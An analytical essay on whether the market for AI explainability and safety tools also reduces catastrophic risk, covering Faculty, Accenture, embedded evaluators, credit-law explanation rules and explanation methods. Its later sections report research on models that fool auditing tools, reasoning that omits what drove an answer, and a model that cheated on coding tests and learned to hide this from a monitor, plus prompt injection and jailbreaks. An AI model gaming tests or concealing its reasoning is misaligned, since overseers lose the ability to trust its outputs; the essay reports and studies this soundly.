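# Commercial incentives for AI explainability and safety tools, and their relation to long-term safety

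## The claim that safety tools pay for themselves

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) for paying clients often describe safety as good business. Customers want systems they can understand and rely on, so they will pay for safety tools, meaning software and services that explain, test, monitor or constrain AI. In a more ambitious version of this view, the same tools will also help make far more powerful AI safe. Sales of these tools would then fund part of the work of preventing an AI catastrophe, even without action from regulators or philanthropists.

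Faculty, a London company, made the ambitious version of this claim in 2019. It had started in 2014 as ASI Data Science, running a training programme that gave people with doctorates two months of commercial experience so that they could get jobs as data scientists. It went on to build AI systems for companies and public bodies, including an early-warning system for the National Health Service (NHS) during the Covid-19 pandemic. Marc Warner, its co-founder and chief executive, told an investor in Phoenix Court's *Voices that Matter* (2026) that the founders wanted to work on applications and "just really didn't want to go into research".

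### Faculty's essay

Faculty's *Safety from the start* (2019) is a short first-person piece by a founder who had trained as a physicist. It begins with the author, then a doctoral student, coming across the blog Overcoming Bias, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that powerful AI threatened humanity more than global warming or pandemics did. The author doubted that "a bunch of internet weirdos" could have noticed this before the United Nations. Over a decade later, the author had come to agree at least that very powerful AI belongs on a short list of threats with asteroids, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

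The worry concerned superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, which Faculty thought was a long way off in 2019. Many experts said it was decades or centuries away. The author compared training a model to firing clay in a kiln, because training locked the model into a single task. The argument for starting work anyway was an analogy with an asteroid. If people learned that one would hit the Earth in a few decades, they would put scientists and engineers to work now rather than wait 39 years and hope to pull together at the end.

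Faculty set up a safety research group that would start with near-term problems and work up to long-term ones. Concrete problems suited a company that built things for clients, and the author thought that they had often advanced scientific fields faster than philosophy had. Faculty expected to wait "five or so years" for any commercial benefit. It would then reinvest the money in more research, creating a "positive flywheel".

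The forecast was "wrong, in a wonderful way", because the near-term work helped with ordinary projects immediately. Explainability and robustness were vital to any model that had to perform well, as were fairness and privacy to any business that wanted to avoid lawsuits. This is a company's account of its own experience, without revenue figures or named clients, and it ends by inviting interested readers to contact the company. It is still useful testimony, since the author had expected the opposite.

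Faculty returns to superintelligence in a footnote, which answers an objection to the asteroid analogy. The objection is that people understand the physics of asteroids, but nobody knows what technology a superintelligence will run on. Someone who had tried to make cars safe before their invention would probably have ended up with "high friction horseshoes". Faculty replies that nobody will know which technology was the right one to study until a superintelligence exists, and by then it will be too late to begin. It adds that there are "very good reasons" to think that some of the tooling, particularly explainability and robustness, carries over to much more complex algorithms, but it does not list them. That sentence, at the end of the footnote, is the whole argument connecting the sale of tools to the prevention of catastrophe, and it covers only two of the four properties.

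### The four properties

A model is fair if it shows no unjustified differences in how it treats groups of people, as measured by a stated test. One such test is whether the model is equally accurate for each group. *AI safety in healthcare* (Holdship, 2025), an article by a data scientist at Faculty, gives the example of an X-ray model that identifies fractures more accurately in men than in women.

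A model is robust if it keeps behaving correctly when inputs are unusual, differ from the training data or come from an attacker. Holdship describes a British screening programme in which a routine software upgrade to the mammography equipment caused a cancer-detecting model to triple the share of patients it flagged, although neither the model nor the rate of cancer had changed.

In the essay, privacy means not revealing private information. A support chatbot trained on customers' emails should not give one customer's address to another.

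Explainability means being able to give people a usable account of why a model produced an output. Faculty forecast Covid admissions for the NHS using test statistics, past admissions and mobile phone data. It ran the forecast with and without each source and showed users how much each one had changed the prediction. This is one of several explainability techniques. Holdship thinks the more important result was trust, because decision-makers chose to follow the forecasts. A client will pay for that trust, but it is deserved only if the explanation is accurate.

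Faculty's *AI Ethics & Safety*, a page for prospective clients, presents these properties as the "four pillars" of AI safety. It gives business reasons for caring about them: failures "jeopardise business performance and reputation", and built-in explainability "fulfils regulatory requirements". The page does not mention superintelligence, but this is not underhand, since a hospital or a retailer has no particular reason to pay for protection against it.

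But a firm can do well on all four pillars for every client without reducing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. When a mammogram model goes wrong, patients suffer, but the hospital can switch it off and go back to its radiologists. A catastrophe would harm people who never bought anything, and there may be nobody left who can switch the system off.

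### Three kinds of firm

Which companies could reduce catastrophic risk depends on what each one builds. Faculty, an applied AI firm, builds and deploys AI systems for clients but does not train the most advanced general models. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train those models and sell access to businesses and the public. Tool vendors sell safety tooling on its own. One of them, Goodfire, has a platform for analysing what goes on inside a model. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

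Some companies do more than one of these things. Apollo Research, which published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour and also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Faculty does projects for clients and also sells a software platform.

The distinction matters because frontier labs build the most capable models, while the hospitals and retailers that want explainable predictions are mostly clients of other firms. A tool that an applied AI firm builds for a hospital can lower catastrophic risk only if a frontier lab adopts it or, as happened with Faculty, hires people who learned their skills by building it.

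### From the essay to the sale

Faculty's *Lesson 10 OpenAI*, a chapter in a promotional book about its customers, describes the later work. OpenAI brought in Faculty to test the safety of o1, a model that reasoned markedly better than earlier ones. Faculty also assessed general-purpose models for the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), the government body that tests advanced models. Faculty's methods ranged from expert questioning to randomised controlled trials, which compared what bad actors might achieve with and without a model's help. It also piloted "unlearning", an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. According to Phoenix Court, Faculty worked closely with Anthropic too.

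This is much closer to catastrophic risk than a fracture detector is, and Faculty warns that if people get AI safety wrong, "we'll lose control of our future". But the sales argument has reversed. In 2019, tools developed for client projects were supposed to help make superintelligence safe. Here, Faculty offers the safety techniques it used with OpenAI and the UK institute as a "suite of tools" for any business that worries about its chatbot offering ruinous discounts. It argues that nearly every alignment problem at a frontier lab has a parallel in an ordinary organisation. That may well be true, and it would show that work on frontier models has uses in ordinary business. The footnote makes a different claim, and either claim could be true without the other.

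Accenture, a consultancy based in Dublin, agreed to buy Faculty on 6 January 2026 and completed the purchase in March. The companies did not disclose the terms. BusinessCloud put the price above $1 billion, and two of Faculty's investors, Apax Digital and Mercuri, said the deal had made it a "unicorn", a start-up worth at least that much. About 400 staff moved to Accenture, and Warner became its chief technology officer.

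The price Accenture paid for Faculty is weak evidence that safety tools pay for themselves, because Accenture bought the whole company and nobody has said what share of the value lay in safety work. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) describes the purchase as part of the consultancy's effort to recast itself as a leader in AI. City AM's *Accenture bets on British AI talent with Faculty buy* suggests that Accenture wanted the people even more than the products. Faculty presents its main product, Frontier, as a way for leadership teams to set policies that bind every AI system in an organisation, while Bloomberg describes it as a product "designed to synthesize business data". It may do both, but a buyer could want the data synthesis and care little about the policy controls.

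The sale announcements repeatedly use the word "safe", but in a narrower sense than it had in 2019. When the deal was completed, Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, spoke of leading in "the safe, widespread adoption of AI", a phrase Warner also uses for Faculty's goal. Manish Sharma, Accenture's chief strategy and services officer, said the combined firm would help clients "safely apply and scale AI to reinvent their operations". Warner called the next few years "hugely consequential for the world", then turned immediately to the trouble companies will have adapting. In these statements, which BusinessCloud printed, safety concerns how clients roll out AI, whereas in the essay it meant averting a threat to the species. The change shows which meaning of safety the parties thought worth advertising, but it is little evidence of what anyone at Faculty believes, because acquisition notices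 are written for clients and shareholders.

The older meaning returned in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, now Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead a team of evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and test safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reported that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading.

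This looks more like the flywheel of 2019 than anything else in Faculty's history. Faculty learned its craft on client projects and now checks some of the most capable models in existence, and its parent company, which earns its money from client work, is putting up a large sum. But the customer for the evaluation is a frontier lab, and hospitals and retailers did not ask for it.

### The argument in five premises

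Written out in full, the claim that safety tools pay for themselves, and protect against catastrophe as they do so, needs five premises:

1. Customers will pay for explainability, robustness, fairness and privacy.
2. Profit then leads firms to supply enough safety work and to keep funding it.
3. The tools transfer: what firms make for today's systems and customers still works on much more capable systems.
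4. The work has additionality, meaning that it would not have happened anyway, and it does no harm that offsets the benefit.
5. Buyers and investors can tell real safety from claims of it.

Faculty explicitly states the premise about paying customers, which is the one it was best placed to judge. In the footnote, it also states the premise about transfer for explainability and robustness.

The essay only partly addresses whether profit will supply enough safety research. Its flywheel argument is that revenue will fund more research, not that the research will be enough. Sufficiency is harder to show, because a client stops paying once its own risks are under control. Having found that near-term work sold, the author also promises to push the science deeper and build it into products, but does not return to the long-term plan of working up to superintelligence.

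Faculty implies, but does not state, that its work adds safety tools that other firms would not have built. But if explainability and robustness make ordinary AI work better, competitors unconcerned with superintelligence also have good reason to build them. The more clearly a safety tool pays, the less difference it makes that a safety-minded firm built it. Another possible drawback is that tools that make AI dependable enough to sell also speed its spread, which is Faculty's declared aim. Faculty says that safety, "done right", need not reduce capability, and gives the example of cars, which became faster and safer over the same 50 years. That gives clients a reason to buy, but it does not settle whether more capable AI, arriving sooner, is good for everyone else.

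The claim also implicitly assumes that buyers can recognise safety. If they can't, the market rewards whoever describes safety best. Faculty tells prospective clients that explanations and credibility scores will let their teams "always trust predictions". No predictive model can always be trusted, and most clients could not check the promise themselves, so they need someone independent to check it for them.

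Embedded evaluation is an attempt to supply that somebody, and Faculty's appointment shows how awkward it is to arrange. Anthropic pays for the work directly, though it says that pooled or government money would be better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic (2025) had announced an earlier deal in which the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. On the day of the Faculty appointment, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter under which evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the labs they assess, a condition Accenture plainly fails. Anthropic defends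 the choice by arguing that a firm which deploys AI across many industries knows how enterprises use it.

Control over publication is a further difficulty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the talks said both labs had nonetheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. OpenAI signed its first four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable.

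## Explainability: what customers buy and what they get

Faculty was right that organisations will pay for explainability. But they pay for four different reasons, and the reason largely determines what sort of explanation will satisfy them.

Engineers want explanations for debugging. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. One data scientist had a model with 60 features (inputs such as income or age), suspected that five might work just as well, and wanted to know which five. Others hoped to "narrow down where things are broken".

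Lenders also need explanations because the law requires them to tell applicants why they were refused credit. Internal risk committees are another market. In the financial firms that Bhatt and colleagues describe, risk and legal teams had to review every model before its release. They wanted to see how much the output changed when an input changed slightly, since an unexpectedly large jump can mean that the model is unstable.

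Finally, companies buy explanations to reassure the people who use a model or are affected by its decisions. One company in the study wanted to show customers how it had assessed their applications. The NHS managers who used Faculty's Covid forecasts wanted similar explanations.

Of these buyers, only the engineer is likely to find out quickly whether an explanation is true, because a repair based on the wrong feature fails. A compliance department needs a letter that will hold up against a complaint, and a committee needs grounds for approval. A plausible but false explanation can meet both needs, and it can reassure users just as well as a true one.

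### The legal duty to explain

In American consumer lending, the law created the demand for explainability. For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, have required lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant their specific principal reasons. Falling short of the qualifying score does not count as a specific reason. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires credit bureaus to list the main factors that lowered a person's score. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) notes that this duty has pushed bureaus such as Experian and Equifax to work on AI models that produce clearer "reason codes".

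In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued a circular on credit refusals by complex algorithms. It said that a lender could not excuse a failure to give reasons on the grounds that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault). On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 documents, including this circular and a later one on the sample forms that lenders use for refusals (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty to give reasons survives because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, and NCLC (2025), a consumer-law centre, has explained to lawyers how they can still use the withdrawn texts in court. But lenders probably have less reason to fear that the regulator will challenge them over opaque models.

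The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

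SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a detailed but anonymous blog post, describes the ruling. A company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand the decision and challenge it. Providing the algorithm or a description of every computational step is not enough. The court suggested that a company might tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

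For loans, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further, and its provisions have applied since 20 November 2026. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, compares it with the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Court of Justice read that word broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that an agency's score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The directive avoids this difficulty because it applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing. The borrower can then request a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and ask for human intervention and a review.

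Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system, such as one for recruitment or credit scoring, to reach a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*.

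The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left that date unchanged but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For uses such as hiring and credit, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 86 therefore already applies, but the classification it depends on does not, and it is unclear how much anyone can obtain under it before December 2027. Górski argues that credit applicants cannot rely on it in any case, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right, and the Consumer Credit Directive provides it for loans.

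For companies that sell explanation tools, the postponement matters more than Article 86 does. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, it covers the requirements for high-risk systems as well as their classification. Among these is a duty on developers to give the businesses that use their systems the means to interpret the output. That would create exactly the kind of paying customer that Faculty had in mind. Those businesses can now wait, and a system already in service when the rules start to apply will generally escape them unless its design later changes significantly. (Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their systems into line.)

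One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published only one, on quality management. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased with the extra time. In August, Kowalski (2026) noted in *AI Act* that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament.

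Credit law requires true explanations. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered, and the Court of Justice likewise required an explanation of the principles actually applied. But an applicant with a single refusal letter cannot test whether it is accurate.

### From a score to a reason

When a model combines hundreds of features, a lender cannot read off the principal reason for a refusal. It usually relies on a post-hoc explanation, which software computes after the fact from the model's inputs and outputs. The most common kind among the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied was the Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among members whose contributions depend on one another. Applied to a model, the method divides the score among the features.

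Suppose a model scores loan applicants on two features, income and debt. With neither feature known, the score is 50, the average for all applicants. For one applicant, the score is 70 with only income known, 45 with only debt known, and 55 with both. Together, the two features raise the score by 5 points, and the task is to divide those 5 points between them.

The difficulty is that a feature's contribution depends on what the model already knows. Shapley's solution is to introduce the features in every possible order, note how much each one changes the score when its turn comes, and take the average:

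| Order | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 70 − 50 = +20 | 55 − 70 = −15 |
| Debt first, then income | 55 − 45 = +10 | 45 − 50 = −5 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | +15 | −10 |

The two averages sum to +5, so they account for the whole change. If the lender requires a score of 60, it refuses this applicant and can give debt as the principal reason.

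In general, *v*(*S*) is the score when the model is given only the features in the set *S*. The Shapley value of a feature *i* is the average of *v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*) over all possible orders of the features, where *S* contains the features that come before *i* in each order. The 60 features in the data scientist's model have 2⁶⁰ possible combinations, more than a billion billion, so programs such as SHAP, the best-known software for the purpose, usually rely on samples or shortcuts.

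It is also unclear what it means for a feature to be unknown. Most models cannot run with an applicant's debt left blank, so the software typically fills in values from other applicants and averages the results. Many of these made-up applicants are unlike any real person, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage, yet the explanation depends partly on the model's outputs for them.

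Averaging also discards information. In the example, income is worth 20 points when the debt is unknown but only 10 once the debt is known, so the two features interact. Suppose a second model gives the same applicant 50, 65, 40 and 55 in the same four situations. In that model, income always adds 15 points and debt always subtracts 10, whichever comes first. The two models work differently but produce identical Shapley values, so nobody who saw only the explanation could tell which model it came from.

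Applicants also can't tell from a value of −10 how much debt they would have to repay. To learn that, they need a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision. This is closer to what the Court of Justice suggested, but Bhatt and colleagues found that many programs had trouble identifying changes a real person could make and used crude approximations instead.

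### Who reads the explanations

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed two groups. The first was about 20 data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, which sells such tools and employed one of the study's authors, led those interviews, so they may overstate the need. The second group was about 30 people at about 20 organisations, who described how their organisations had used explanations in practice. The study describes the situation in 2019, mostly among members of one industry partnership, but it remains useful because the researchers asked who actually read the explanations.

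Engineers were the audience for explanations in five of the eight deployments that the study describes in detail. Loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators were the audience in the other three. The explanation did not go to the borrower or the patient in any of the eight. Organisations said they held back because explanations sometimes reflected accidental patterns in the data, took too long to compute while a user waited, or could leak private information about the people in the training data. A research scientist recalled that senior managers had "strongly advised and marketed" explainability, and in some organisations it had become a formality.

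The way organisations judged explanations is more worrying. They generally treated human experts' opinions as the correct answer, and many wanted the model's explanations to match the experts' intuitions as closely as possible. That works well when the expert is right and the model has learned the same thing. But if a model relies on something no expert would suspect, an accurate explanation will look wrong, and an organisation that selects for agreement may reject it.

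Later surveys suggest that many companies worry about explainability but fewer act on it. In early 2024 McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, surveyed 1,363 people in business. *Building AI Trust* (2024) reported that 40% of them considered explainability a key risk in adopting generative AI, while only 17% said their organisations were working to reduce it. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, which had 1,993 respondents, problems with explainability were the second most common kind of harm that organisations had experienced from AI, after inaccuracy, but were not among the risks that organisations most often tried to reduce.

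The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which do not sell AI products, surveyed 118 financial firms for *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024). Forty-six per cent said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. Firms have some reason to overstate their understanding to a regulator, so the true level may be lower. Many of these firms had bought AI without an explanation that satisfied them, even if they wanted one in principle.

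Market forecasts are more optimistic. Mohammadi and colleagues cite one by Next Move Strategy Consulting, which estimated worldwide sales of explainable AI at $4.4 billion in 2021 and expected them to reach $21 billion by 2030. A firm that sells market reports has an interest in large numbers, and such totals depend heavily on which products count as explainable.

Górski's reading of the research helps explain this. Banks give explainability high priority, but legal rules are one of the main reasons, and the motivation weakens considerably without them. In a survey of AI in legal practice, users cared more about a tool's performance than its explainability. Many banks also choose simpler models that their own staff can interpret, so they meet their need for explainability without buying an explanation tool.

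Some of the demand that Faculty observed in 2019 was therefore probably for compliance. Companies will pay to comply, but this demand can shrink or be delayed when legislators change a deadline.

### Whether the explanations are true

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues tested whether a dishonest company could make a discriminatory model look innocent. LIME, like SHAP, explains a single decision by feeding the model many altered versions of the case and recording how the output changes. It then fits a simple model to those results and presents it as the explanation. The altered cases often look unlike real ones, so the researchers could train a detector to distinguish them from real ones.

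They then built models that applied one rule to real cases and another to artificial ones. One model used records of German borrowers. When the detector identified a real applicant, the model based its decision on gender alone. When it identified an artificial case, the model switched to a harmless rule about the size of loan repayments relative to income. LIME's explanations ranked the harmless feature first. The method also worked on SHAP, though less well. A regulator who relied on these explanations could have approved a model that discriminated by gender when it assessed real applicants.

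The experiment shows that an auditor cannot take an explanation that reveals no problems as proof that the model has none. It does not show that companies deceive auditors this way, and Slack and colleagues had to set out to deceive. The result undermines the case for explanations as a safeguard far more than the case for them as an aid to honest engineers, who have no reason to build the detector.

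Honest engineers face a different problem, because respectable methods often contradict one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they often ran into such contradictions. Two methods might pick different features as most important, rank the same features differently, or disagree about whether a feature raised or lowered the score. The researchers confirmed the problem by comparing six popular methods on tabular, text and image data. They found that practitioners had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations, and many went with a favourite method or whichever result matched their intuition.

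If one method attributes a refusal to debt and another to a short credit history, the lender can put either reason in the refusal letter and cite a recognised technique in its defence. It could even choose the reason least likely to provoke a complaint. The applicant, who sees only one explanation, will not know there was another.

More recently, researchers have questioned whether such explanations suit the legal purpose at all. According to SmarterArticles, three scholars in Germany concluded that the most popular methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, reveal whether a decision was wrong. The loan example makes this plausible, because the values +15 and −10 would account for the score of 55 equally well if the applicant deserved an 80. A systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, which SmarterArticles also summarises, found that most academic work meant to connect explanation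 methods with legal duties fails to do so.

Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies but the applicant learns nothing of use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes up a similar argument from Edwards and Veale, that even an accurate list of influences is not a meaningful explanation if the person cannot use it to contest or correct the decision. Górski would have lenders justify their decisions instead, much as a judge gives reasons in law and fact without describing the activity of neurons. That might well serve borrowers better, but such a justification addresses whether the bank had good grounds for its decision and does not explain how the model works internally.

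Using models simple enough to read directly might avoid these problems. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether such models help people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw the weight it gave each feature.

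Participants who could see how the two-feature model worked were better at predicting what it would do, but no better at deciding when to follow it. When a flat was unusual and the model made a large mistake, they were less likely to correct it, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. The participants were members of the public, and a professional valuer might have done better. Even so, the result weakens the case for selling transparency as a safeguard against error, since the explanation was accurate and still did not help people correct the model's mistakes.

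### When the model explains itself

Language models have made explanations much cheaper. Customers no longer need separate software, because many models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer. This written reasoning is far easier to read than a table of Shapley values, but it is also model output, and it may leave out what determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, mentioned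 the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not merely the result of abbreviation.

Both models are now well out of date, and the percentages may not hold for their successors, but omissions are likely to remain hard to detect. The explanations were fluent and sounded reasonable, so nobody could have discovered the omissions just by reading them. The researchers found them only because they had planted the hints themselves and knew what to look for, which a bank reading a chatbot's reasoning about a customer rarely does.

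Written reasoning can still be very informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. They used a weaker model to look for the cheating. It caught 60% of cases when it saw only the first model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning, often because the first model had explicitly written down its plan to cheat.

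The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. At first this reduced the cheating somewhat. With enough training, though, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The pressure to make its explanations look good had made them more pleasing but less useful.

Commercial demand could create the same kind of pressure. If customers prefer tidy, reassuring reasoning, developers have a motive to train models to produce it, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. A company that wanted to keep the reasoning informative would have to leave some of it messy or unsettling, and perhaps not show it to customers at all.

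### Finding bugs, and predicting behaviour

The best reply to these criticisms is that an explanation can be worth buying without being faithful in every respect, because an engineer can treat it as a lead. If an explanation suggests that a model relies heavily on postcodes, the engineer can remove the postcodes, retrain the model and see what changes. Testing a lead takes an afternoon and may prevent a scandal if the lead is true. Górski accepts this use despite the paper's title, saying that engineers can start from these approximations when searching a system for bugs and biases. Bhatt and colleagues likewise found that organisations valued explanations for exposing conflicts between what a model had learned and what experts knew.

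A famous medical case shows how valuable such a discovery can be. In the 1990s, researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. As Mohammadi and colleagues recount, patients in the data who also had asthma were less likely to die. This was only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the problem, because the test data contained the same misleading pattern.

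Mohammadi and colleagues present this as a success for explainable AI, which it is in a broad sense. But the researchers found the error through a simpler system trained on the same records, not through a post-hoc explanation. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recall in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the simpler system had produced a readable rule linking asthma to lower risk. The team inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same thing, and decided against using the network on patients. They also worried that it might have similar errors that the simpler system had not revealed.

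Finding one bug is valuable, but it does not show how many remain. An engineer who repairs an ordinary loan model can accept this, because the next error will show up in complaints or losses and can be fixed then. When a single failure could be catastrophic, people need to know in advance how a system will behave in untested situations, including those where it might do better by hiding what it is doing.

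Hardly anyone who buys explanations for commercial reasons asks for a way to predict what a model will do. A lender's refusal letter has to explain one decision the model has already made, and a bank that has satisfied its regulator with Shapley values has little reason to pay for more. Bhatt and colleagues asked their interviewees about methods that try to explain a model as a whole instead of one output at a time. Some had studied such methods in research, but none reported using them in practice. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, is a more direct attempt to learn what a model will do, but it needs customers other than lenders who have to explain refusals.

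## Robustness, fairness and privacy: which demands overlap with catastrophic risk

Fiddler, which sells explanation tools and led some of the interviews for Bhatt and colleagues, has since found a bigger market in security. In November 2026 CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, announced that it would buy Fiddler and a smaller start-up, Dreadnode. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, takes the price from a Wall Street Journal report and says that Fiddler probably accounts for about four-fifths of it. Fiddler's software still helps developers find the step at which a system went wrong, but it now does this for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. It also blocks attacks on those agents. CrowdStrike (2026) advertises it as a way to see what every agent did, understand why,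 and "prove it stayed within its task".

A company whose AI agents can read its files and send its emails has a more urgent reason to pay for explainability and safety tools than a lender that must explain why it refused a loan. How far that reason overlaps with preventing catastrophe depends on which harms the company fears.

### Accidents, attacks and wrong aims

Robustness covers protection against three problems: accidental changes in the data, attacks by outsiders, and a system that itself pursues the wrong aim.

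Applied AI firms often deal with accidents, such as the upgrade that disrupted Holdship's mammography model. Customers fear that quality will slip unnoticed, so vendors sell monitoring software that compares a model's current inputs and outputs with earlier ones and raises an alarm when they diverge. Such software would have caught the mammography problem quickly. An engineer worried about catastrophe would want the model to recognise unfamiliar cases and refer them to a person before acting, because an alarm raised after many mistakes comes too late if the first was irreversible.

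Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024), which announced the purchase of the start-up Robust Intelligence, listed four risks that the start-up's technology would reduce. Three involve attackers, who choose their inputs to cause a failure. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. In jailbreaking, a user words a request so that the model ignores its own rules. In data poisoning, someone plants corrupted examples in the training data. The fourth risk, "unintentional model outcomes", is broad enough to cover accidents and perhaps much else.

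The model that Baker and colleagues caught cheating on programming tasks is a mild example of a system with a wrong aim. It cheated because its training had rewarded it for passing tests, not because of unusual inputs or outside tampering. Making such a model more robust to either would only make it cheat more reliably. People who fear a loss of human control worry most about wrong aims, since a very capable system might hide its aim or resist correction. They also worry about attacks, because a jailbroken model might help someone build a biological weapon.

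### Filters, red teams and monitors

Security companies sell three main products for AI, and all of them deal chiefly with attackers.

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks each request before it reaches the main model and each answer before it reaches the user. It blocks whatever looks malicious or confidential. Vendors compete on accuracy and speed. When Check Point (2025) announced its purchase of Lakera, it advertised detection rates above 98%, false alarms below 0.5% and a delay of less than 50 milliseconds. On the same day, CrowdStrike (2025) announced that it would buy Pangea and claimed that Pangea's filter stopped attacks with "up to 99% efficacy". According to a footnote, that figure comes from internal tests.

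Even if these numbers are right, they are much more reassuring for a retailer than for someone guarding against a pandemic. If a filter stops 98% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times will get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, since a determined attacker learns from each failure, and a careful company suspends the account long before the hundredth try. But a retailer can tolerate an occasional success, which might cost it a large discount, while a single success may be enough for someone who wants help with a pathogen.

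Filters can also stop some accidents, such as an answer that includes a customer's address. They are poorly suited to catching a model that pursues the wrong aim, because its harmful output may look normal. For example, a filter that looks for malicious requests or leaked passwords would not block a program that passes its tests by cheating.

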